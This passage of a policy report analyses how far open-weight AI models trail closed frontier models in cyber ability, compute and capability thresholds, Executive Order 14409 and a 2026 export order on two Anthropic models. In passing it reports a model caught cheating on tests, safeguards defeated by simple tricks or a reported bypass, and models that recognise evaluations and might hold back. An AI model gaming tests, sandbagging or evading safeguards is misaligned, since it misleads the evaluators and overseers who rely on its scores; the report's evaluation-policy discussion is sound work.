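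The best-known early case of military use involved an American model. Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (November 2024) described ChatBIT, an intelligence tool that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built on Meta's Llama. The evidence came from academic papers, including one from June 2024 by six researchers at three institutions, two of which belonged to the army. Such papers show what the researchers were building, but not whether any unit used it in an operation.

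Meta's policy for Llama 3 prohibited military applications. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, pointed out that such a ban is hard to enforce after release. Meta could not cut off access by closing an account, and suing a Chinese army institute would probably have achieved little.

The Chinese army needs Llama less now. In June 2026, CNAS counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that by December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. US rules have so far exempted open models, and ending that exemption would do the Chinese army little harm while it has better models at home.

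Public evidence of military use of Chinese models is patchy. The clearest case is the psychological warfare unit that worked with a company on a DeepSeek-powered system. The evidence for Alibaba's Qwen is weaker, since the user who mentioned it in the Takaichi case was associated with law enforcement, not the army.

In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Such an agent is software that directs a model, and it can often direct a closed model as easily as an open one, so the finding does not prove that the attackers used downloaded weights. Without a provider's records, an assessor has to rely on academic papers, army purchasing notices and traces left on victims' computers.

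### How far behind the free models are

Raschka estimates the lag using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models' general ability on a single scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December, the lag had grown to 93 days because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight release. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

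Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch's capabilities index that covers only cyber tests. In mid-October, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models with a score of 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and its GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April, which put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best closed models had reached 171 by mid-October, but warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

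Several other groups have made estimates. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, published its own in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used Epoch's general index. Lyptus Research measured the length of the hacking tasks each model could complete, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*.

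| Estimate | Ability compared | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Lee and Barry | Cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| UK AISI | Cyber | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | Models up to February 2026 | 5.7 months |

Open models are not always further behind in hacking than in general ability, despite the pattern in the table. CAISI (2026) found the reverse when it tested Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2, released in June. The model's general ability matched that of an American model from December 2025, six months earlier, while its cyber ability matched that of one from February 2026, four months earlier.

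Developers' choices may explain some of this variation. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced that model's ability to write working exploits before publishing it. Axios reports that other Chinese developers have tuned their models to be better at cyber tasks.

Lee and Barry made their comparison before Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro. On 8 December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. The two did about equally well on three new simulated networks, which implies a lag of about five months when K3.1 Pro's weights came out. UK AISI concluded that the gap had stayed broadly the same since July. Moonshot's trimming apparently didn't prevent this result, perhaps because breaking into a network takes many skills besides writing exploits.

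Estimates of how far open models lag behind the frontier can differ by several months depending on the test questions. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong forum post analyzing 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. A model may also cheat, and Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular caught GLM-5.3 doing so in some of its tests. Both problems make an open model look closer to the frontier than it is.

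The cyber estimates, most of which fall between four and seven months, are more useful for assessing hacking, while Raschka's estimate of three months is more useful for office work, software development and propaganda.

### CAISI's tests of Kimi and DeepSeek

CAISI's tests help show what an attacker can do with one model but not another, which a lag in months doesn't show. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published in July 2026, has the most detailed results.

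The testers asked Kimi K3 to build exploits for 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, with partial credit for intermediate steps. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's computer. The best American models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none. The testers had turned off the American models' system-level safeguards, so those models would have given an ordinary customer less help.

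In a second test, each model had to attack a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven out of ten for the strongest American models. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

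The earlier evaluations show how quickly the alternatives have improved. CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025, found that the company's models trailed American ones in performance, security and cost. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. CAISI examined DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026, and UK AISI later tested it on 70 short cyber tasks. V4 Pro did about as well as a Claude model released five months before it. CAISI's earlier finding on cost no longer holds for every task. UK AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, V4 Pro cost $0.28 for each task it solved reliably, while the comparable Claude model cost $12.50.

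These scores are a starting point for estimating uplift. In July 2026, an American model without safeguards would have let a hacking unit that otherwise had only free models build complete exploits for about half of the Chrome flaws instead of none. By the end of September, GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits too. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also found that simple tricks defeated its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The uplift from an American model had shrunk sharply in two months, although no American company had changed who could use its models.

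### Estimating the delay

An assessor can use the lag to estimate how long denying access would delay an adversary. Suppose an American provider tries to keep a state's hackers from using its newest model. If it succeeds, they have to wait until a free model reaches the same level, which takes roughly the current lag, L months. If it fails, they don't have to wait at all. When a share q of attempts to deny access fails, the average delay is:

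(1 − q) × L

If L is 6.5 months, the middle of Epoch AI's cyber estimate, and q is 0.5, the delay is about 3.25 months. Nobody has measured q, because providers can't count the users they fail to notice, so its value here is an assumption. The table shows the delay for other values, including a lag of nine months, the middle of the estimate from private benchmarks.

| Lag | 10% of attempts fail | 50% fail | 90% fail |
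|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.7 months | 1.5 months | 0.3 months |
| 6.5 months | 5.9 months | 3.3 months | 0.7 months |
| 9 months | 8.1 months | 4.5 months | 0.9 months |

An average delay of 3.25 months means that half of the hackers get the model at once and the other half wait 6.5 months. If a unit tries three times, with an even chance of getting in each time, the provider keeps it out only one time in eight, and the average delay falls to about 0.8 months. But getting in once doesn't guarantee lasting access, as the bans in the 2025 espionage case showed.

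According to Lyptus Research's data, the length of hacking tasks that the best models can complete, measured by how long a human would need, has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, a 3.25-month delay leaves an adversary with a model that can handle tasks about two-thirds as long as the best models can. But progress in hacking is uneven. When a new model can suddenly do something its predecessors couldn't, as Mythos Preview could in April 2026, even a short delay can prevent an adversary from using a whole kind of attack.

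The formula also assumes that models with the same test score are equally useful in a real operation. The simulated network in CAISI's test had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker. A spy who wants to stay inside a ministry's network for a year needs a model that can avoid notice, and the open-weight model might be much further behind at that. UK AISI may have erred in the opposite direction, because its testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, whereas a skilled hacking unit would.

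Distillation links L to q. When Chinese developers copy answers from American models, their models catch up sooner, so a provider that blocks this copying also lengthens the lag for everyone who relies on the free models. If that added two months (an invented figure), L would rise to 8.5 months and the delay to 4.25. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at writing exploits than at other tasks. American safeguards may have blocked the answers that would have taught it to write them.

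Computing power matters most to the poorer adversaries. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, needs many chips to run, and more computing makes the same model more capable. When Lyptus Research let GPT-5.3 Codex process ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of task it could complete rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. A North Korean unit with few chips could therefore be further behind than the published lag suggests. The extra lag is probably small for a single operation, because UK AISI estimated that a full attempt on the simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2.

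The lag may also differ between China and the other three covered nations. Zhipu at first offered GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, and Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro to be worse at writing exploits before publishing it. Chinese security services might get early access to a model like GLM-5.3, or the original version of one like K3.1 Pro, by asking the company. Iran and North Korea would more likely have to wait for the public release, unless Beijing shared the models with them.

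### What a few months can buy

The best argument for denying access is that it gives defenders time to fix their software. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of trusted defenders in April 2026, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before free models caught up. UK AISI calls this interval "preparation time". Attackers can no longer use the flaws repaired in those months, even after they get an equally good model.

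After a flaw is found, the software's maker has to write a fix and every user has to install it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) shows that the delay between those two steps can be dangerous. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, worked backwards from such fixes to the flaws they repaired and built working exploits for six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A head start therefore helps most with software that updates itself within hours, and least with equipment such as a hospital scanner that technicians service once a year.

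Defenders may also have too much work to finish in a few months. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 that strained the people who respond to attacks. Lambert takes the strain as a sign that the system is working, since more people are now patching, but expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

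Anthropic gave defenders a head start by giving them Mythos Preview and withholding it from almost everyone else. Barring foreign users from a model already on general sale would achieve less, because American criminals could still buy it, foreign hackers could still try proxies, and defenders in friendly countries would lose a tool they could have used in the meantime.

Sceptics reply that a few months is too little to justify the harm to allies and the lost sales. A ban that keeps Russia 3.25 months behind in its first year still keeps it only 3.25 months behind in its fifth, but American companies lose foreign revenue every year. Some customers also turned to Chinese models after the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, and a customer that has rebuilt its software around a Chinese model such as Kimi may not switch back.

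Which side is right depends on how many people the measure affects. Suppose, using invented dollar figures, that a frontier model would let a North Korean unit steal $10 million a month more than a free one would. A delay of 3.25 months would save its victims about $32 million. That would easily justify an investigation to find and close the unit's accounts, but not a worldwide ban that cost American developers $500 million in sales. A ban would be justified only if it prevented a far greater harm, such as attacks on power grids that a free model couldn't yet carry out.

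### Did chip controls speed up Chinese progress?

The US government has tried to lengthen the lag by restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. Critics argue that the restrictions shortened it instead, because Chinese developers who couldn't buy enough of the best American chips had to learn to do more with each one, and Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers gained customers who could no longer buy American. These critics say the controls helped produce the cheap, efficient models that now compete with American ones around the world, and DeepSeek's low prices are consistent with that.

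The usual rebuttal is that a chip shortage can make a company more efficient and still leave it worse off. Chinese developers might have advanced faster with both the new methods and more chips. American developers can also use efficient methods that Chinese rivals publish, on far more hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the United States has received 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%.

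The history of Chinese models also counts against the strongest version of the critics' argument. A timeline in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) dates Zhipu's release of GLM-130B to August 2022, two months before Washington imposed its first broad controls on AI chips. Moonshot says it used substantially more computing power to train K3.1 Pro by reinforcement learning than for K3. If the White House is right that Moonshot also used American servers in Thailand, the company had not found a full substitute for American chips.

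Trends in the lag show that China has not fallen steadily further behind under the controls, but they can't show what the lag would have been without them. UK AISI found that the cyber lag narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months by July 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag in general ability of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The LessWrong analysis found the smallest lag around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

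The rebuttal seems stronger, partly because the critics have to explain why having fewer chips would leave a developer ahead of where it would otherwise have been. But the lag may be the wrong measure of what the controls achieve, since it compares only each side's best model and not how many copies each side can run. A Chinese agency would need very few chips to use K3.1 Pro against one foreign ministry. To run 10,000 copies against companies and governments across Asia, it would have to compete for chips with Moonshot, Alibaba and all their customers, in a country that has received about a seventh as much new computing power as the United States.

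## Capability thresholds in the AI Diffusion Rule and Executive Order 14409

Chip controls limit how much computing a country can do for any purpose. Controls on models need a threshold, a level of training compute or tested ability at which a model is covered. The US government has tried both kinds of threshold. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration required licences to export models trained with more than a set amount of computing. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the National Security Agency (NSA) to identify models by testing how well they hack.

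### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department issued the first measure, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025. Its text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cites intelligence assessments that AI could help with military operations, weapons of mass destruction, hacking and mass surveillance. H.R. 7058 lists much the same dangers, plus propaganda.

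The rule required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of certain closed models, anywhere in the world. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the requirement for weights applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (an operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication). ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* adds that the count included later training as well as pretraining, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by moving work into later stages.

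Under the rule, officials would normally approve exports of weights to companies headquartered in 18 favoured allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They would normally refuse exports to companies headquartered elsewhere, so an Indian bank faced the same presumption of refusal as a Chinese one. A separate exception let companies from the United States and the favoured countries take weights almost anywhere except countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. An American cloud company could therefore have run a closed model in its own data centre in Mumbai, but would have needed a licence to give the weights to an Indian company.

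The rule also set security conditions for storing advanced models abroad, because some thieves can reach a copy in Mumbai more easily than one in Virginia. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that the rule also covered certain weights produced outside the United States if the developer had used advanced chips made with American technology. For example, a company that trained a closed model on American servers in Thailand might have needed a licence to move the weights to Beijing.

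The company could have avoided that requirement by publishing the weights, because the rule exempted open-weight models. According to Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025), the exemption reflected how the government then weighed such models' risks and benefits. The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, even if its training had taken more than 10^26 operations.

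That second exemption was sensible, but it would have ended most controls quickly. At the lags measured in 2026, a closed model would no longer have required a license after roughly three to seven months.

The rule dealt with only a small part of the access problem. It applied to lawful transfers of weights, and its security conditions could have made theft from foreign data centres harder. The licence requirement did not cover hosted access or distillation, since neither involves a transfer of weights.

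The AI Diffusion Rule largely avoided the question of foreign staff. Export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. ArentFox Schiff reports that the rule exempted permanent employees of companies based in the favoured countries. Without an exemption, developers that employ many foreign engineers might have needed a licence for each one who worked with the weights. The exemption let those engineers keep working, but it also meant the rule did little to address the risk from insiders.

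Companies never had to comply with the rule. The compliance deadline was 15 May 2025, and that month Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Commerce also promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement rule. In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (2025) official record of the rule still showed the rescission only as an item on the regulatory agenda. The licence requirement therefore seems to have remained in the regulations for more than a year after Commerce announced its rescission. Until Commerce formally withdraws the rule, exporters depend on a promise of non-enforcement, which is easier to reverse than a repeal.

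### How to estimate training compute

The number of operations needed to train a model depends mainly on its size and the amount of text it learns from. A common approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

For each token, the chips perform about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token, so the formula counts only those active weights.

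Developers rarely publish these figures, so outsiders have to guess. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov suggested that some of Anthropic's Opus 4 models might have 450 billion active weights and have trained on about 60 tokens for each one. That makes 27 trillion tokens, and the estimate is:

6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 operations

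This is about 27% below the threshold. If 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of their maximum, the training would take about 12 weeks.

Nesov had earlier guessed that the same models had 650 billion active weights and used 120 training tokens per active weight, which comes to about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. A well-informed outsider's estimates thus fell on both sides of the threshold, so officials would need the developer's training records to enforce such a rule.

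### What Anthropic disclosed

The threshold of 10^26 operations remained in use after the AI Diffusion Rule ended. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use it to define frontier models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, many with considerably fewer. Some of them advanced the frontier. The total includes later training, so the AI Diffusion Rule's broad way of counting would not have put them above that threshold.

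The threshold might still have covered the most dangerous models. The disclosure's word "most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov thinks that Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's most capable lines, probably exceeded the threshold. In that case, the rule might have covered Mythos Preview but missed the Opus models, which were powerful enough to appear in many of Anthropic's reports of state misuse.

Even if the threshold covered the best models in 2026, it would cover fewer equally capable models each year. Kaplan credits better training methods for most of the recent gains in capability. He expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any training run, though it would still need a lot of computing power for experiments and for creating training data. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that newer methods have since cut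 the requirement to a third. If both guesses are right, a developer could now train an equally capable model with 10^26 operations, which is right at the threshold.

Anthropic wants governments to lower the training compute threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that, according to co-founder Sam McCandlish, the company supported 10^26 FLOPs in California as a starting point and has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. If training became three times as efficient every year, a threshold ten times lower would offset only about two years of progress. It would also cover many models that pose little danger.

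Only Anthropic can check its figures, and it has a stake in how governments regulate AI. But it is unlikely to be trying to escape regulation, because McCandlish volunteered that he expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. He thinks Anthropic trains models more efficiently than they do.

Compute is still a useful measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, without designing a test or eliciting the model's full capabilities. A low compute threshold is therefore a good way to decide which developers must report to the government. But two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in capability, so such a threshold is poorly suited to deciding which models a government should keep from Iran.

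### A proposal to measure pretraining loss

Kaplan was responding to a November 2026 proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Loss takes account of improvements in training methods, which compute does not. It also gives an early warning, since developers can measure it before they use reinforcement learning to teach the model to write software or carry out long tasks. But that later training can add a great deal of ability. 机器之心 reports these figures from the two companies' charts and Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many tests:

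| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so losses are comparable only between models from the same company. A loss limit of 0.89 for OpenAI's models would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, which was more capable.

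Kaplan also thinks that developers could make their models' loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for low loss. Making a finished model look worse on capability tests would usually mean selling a worse product or lying. A limit that covers only pretraining could also push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. These are good reasons not to rely on loss alone, but a government could still use it to identify new models that deserve testing.

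### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), relies on tests of finished or nearly finished models. It instructed the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" within 60 days, and to set the score, or other level, at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

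The same agencies had to design a voluntary arrangement with developers. A developer can ask whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. For example, if a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 March 2027, the government could start testing it as early as 30 January. The general public would get the model later, but the order does not specify how much later.

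The purpose is to give defenders a head start, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The order also tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A new clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, is supposed to coordinate efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes. If these measures work, the order could reduce the harm from an adversary's access without preventing that access.

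The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several ways the arrangement could fail. Developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. The government would also collect sensitive details of the best models in its own systems, which would attract spies. The order provides no new money for this work.

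Executive Order 14409 doesn't directly mention foreign adversaries' access, and NSA designation alone doesn't restrict a covered model's export. Designation could still help assess the danger, because it would identify models whose loss to China or Russia would matter. But the benchmark is classified, so outsiders can't compare a designated model with the free models adversaries already have.

### The unpublished framework

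The White House announced that it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended or heard about meetings between officials and companies in early August.

Sources told Axios' *Scoop* that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release,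 and many companies with less advanced models seemed likely to be left out.

"State-of-the-art" is a troublesome test because it is relative. A model that can break into a power company remains dangerous after a competitor releases a better one, but it may no longer be state-of-the-art. If officials apply the phrase strictly, the second-best developer could release a model with the same dangerous ability and avoid review. The order's original idea of a fixed level of hacking ability makes more sense as a test.

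The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so reviewing them is less useful. The administration also wants American companies to publish more models and compete with Chinese ones. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said the administration was "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source".

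The second reason is stronger than the first. A review can measure what a model can do without safeguards, and for an open model that knowledge can change the outcome only before publication. If testers found that an American model could write exploits for most new browser flaws, its developer could delay publication while defenders fixed the flaws. After publication, anyone in Pyongyang with enough chips could use the model.

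The exclusion does little harm while the best American open-weight models trail both closed American models and open Chinese ones. The government could not have required Moonshot to submit Kimi K3.1 Pro anyway. But if the policy succeeds and American companies start publishing frontier models, the exclusion will apply to the releases that most need review.

### Secrecy and the charge of licensing

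The framework was still unpublished in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that by then the advocacy group Protect Democracy was criticising the framework and federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the secrecy. A coalition of groups from the left and right also asked for it to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the large developers had read the rules, while officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

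There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, since developers could train their models on published questions and an adversary could learn from them which hacking skills the NSA considers most dangerous. Neither concern justifies hiding the procedure, because a developer could know how long a review takes, who conducts it and how to dispute the result without seeing the questions.

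The NSA also sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the assessments. The centres' staff already do classified work and don't depend on AI companies for money. The paper also recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners, which might include allied governments. An extra check takes time, which is a disadvantage when the review may last only 30 days, but the centres could examine the benchmark before a model arrived for review.

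In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The order, however, states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. Participation is voluntary, and the order sets no penalty for refusing.

That answer is correct about the order but doesn't cover the government's other powers. The order expressly preserves agencies' existing legal authority, and the Commerce Department used its export authority against two Anthropic models in the same month. A developer deciding whether to submit its next model would have to consider that officials could do the same to a company that refused. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the Commerce Department's action affects companies' willingness to comply.

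Whether the framework is voluntary therefore depends on what happens to a developer that declines a review. Critics would have to withdraw much of their charge that it is not voluntary if a developer released a state-of-the-art closed model without a review and kept its contracts and export rights. If officials threatened the developer with an export order, the framework would work like a licence, but without the published criteria, deadlines and appeals that a licensing law would normally have.

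### Developers' own thresholds

Developers also set their own thresholds in their safety frameworks. They name abilities that would create an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, then test new models for those abilities. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates directly measures the model's uplift.

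Such trials are hard to interpret unless they are large. Suppose 5 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 15 of another 50 succeed with it. The model seems to add 20 percentage points to the success rate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 35. A developer with a threshold of 10 points could not be sure that the model had crossed it. The result also depends on whether the group without the model may use a free open-weight model or only a search engine.

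Developers set thresholds for different capabilities than the government does. Anthropic's thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons and automated AI research but not hacking, while Executive Order 14409 requires a benchmark for hacking but not for biology. A model unusually good at designing biological viruses but ordinary at hacking could cross Anthropic's threshold and stay below the NSA's.

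Anthropic's thresholds lead mainly to recommendations for stronger security, while the NSA's designation leads to a review and early access for defenders. Neither determines which foreign customers can use the model.

All these thresholds depend on accurate tests of what models can do. In 2025, Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, warned that these tests were not on track to play the role that governments and companies expected. In November 2026, the testing organisation METR found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

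### What the tests can miss

Testers can underestimate a model if they fail to draw out its full abilities, a problem called weak elicitation. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on that model's 2024 release, inferred that British government testers had received only shallow access. It warned that users with more time and better techniques might later find dangerous abilities that such testers had missed. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn down or switch off its safety filters.

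The result also depends on how much computing the tester allows. Lyptus Research tested GPT-5.3 Codex with a smaller and a larger computing budget. The NSA's real threshold is secret, but if it were five-hour hacking tasks, the model would have fallen below it on the smaller budget and well above it on the larger one. A state's hackers would use the larger budget for an important target, so testers should too.

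Some models can recognise that they are being tested. 机器之心 reports that Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of this among four recent Claude models in Anthropic's checks for misbehaviour. Those checks did not measure hacking skill, but a model that recognised a test of ability could distort the result by holding back.

An attacker can also combine models that would each stay below a threshold. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* describes how two security companies, Vidoc and Aisle, reported getting results comparable to Mythos Preview's by running several older open-weight models in parallel on the same software. R Street opposes restrictions on open models, and the companies searched programs in which Mythos had already found flaws, which is easier than searching without knowing where to look. Still, the result is a good reason to test whole systems, including the software that directs the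 models, as well as single models.

A test before release cannot measure later improvements. A model's hacking ability may rise without a new version appearing on the NSA's list if its developer trains it further or adds a tool that helps it search a program's code more efficiently. Customers can build such tools too, as the Chinese group did around Claude Code in 2025. Officials could repeat the tests after major changes, but the order sets a period for access only before a model is released to trusted partners.

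Developers can also lower a model's scores. An American developer could stay below a cyber threshold by weakening a model's exploit writing, as Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's. That might be what the NSA wants, provided the ability is really gone. But K3.1 Pro remained good at breaking into simulated networks, so a benchmark that tested mainly exploit writing would have made it seem safer than it was.

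The most capable models may not reach a government tester for months because their developers use them only internally. Anthropic's charts include an unreleased model from November 2026 that scored 186.3 on its capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. Anthropic was already using the new model for its own work. The order ties the 30-day review to a planned release, so a developer that doesn't plan to release a model need not offer it for review, even though a foreign intelligence service would probably want to steal it.

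Kaplan proposes putting independent evaluators inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's, so that they can test such models early. According to 机器之心, Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. The evaluators could also examine the training records, try the models with the company's best tools and repeat the tests when the models improved. The government would still need an agreement on what the evaluators could tell it, and how soon.

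## The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review of new models, the Commerce Department issued a binding order barring all foreign nationals from accessing two models already in use, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off worldwide. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

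### From release to withdrawal

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners who already had Mythos Preview (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). These partners belonged to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access. Within days, the government learned that researchers at Amazon had reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards.

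At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

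Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. The company couldn't check nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

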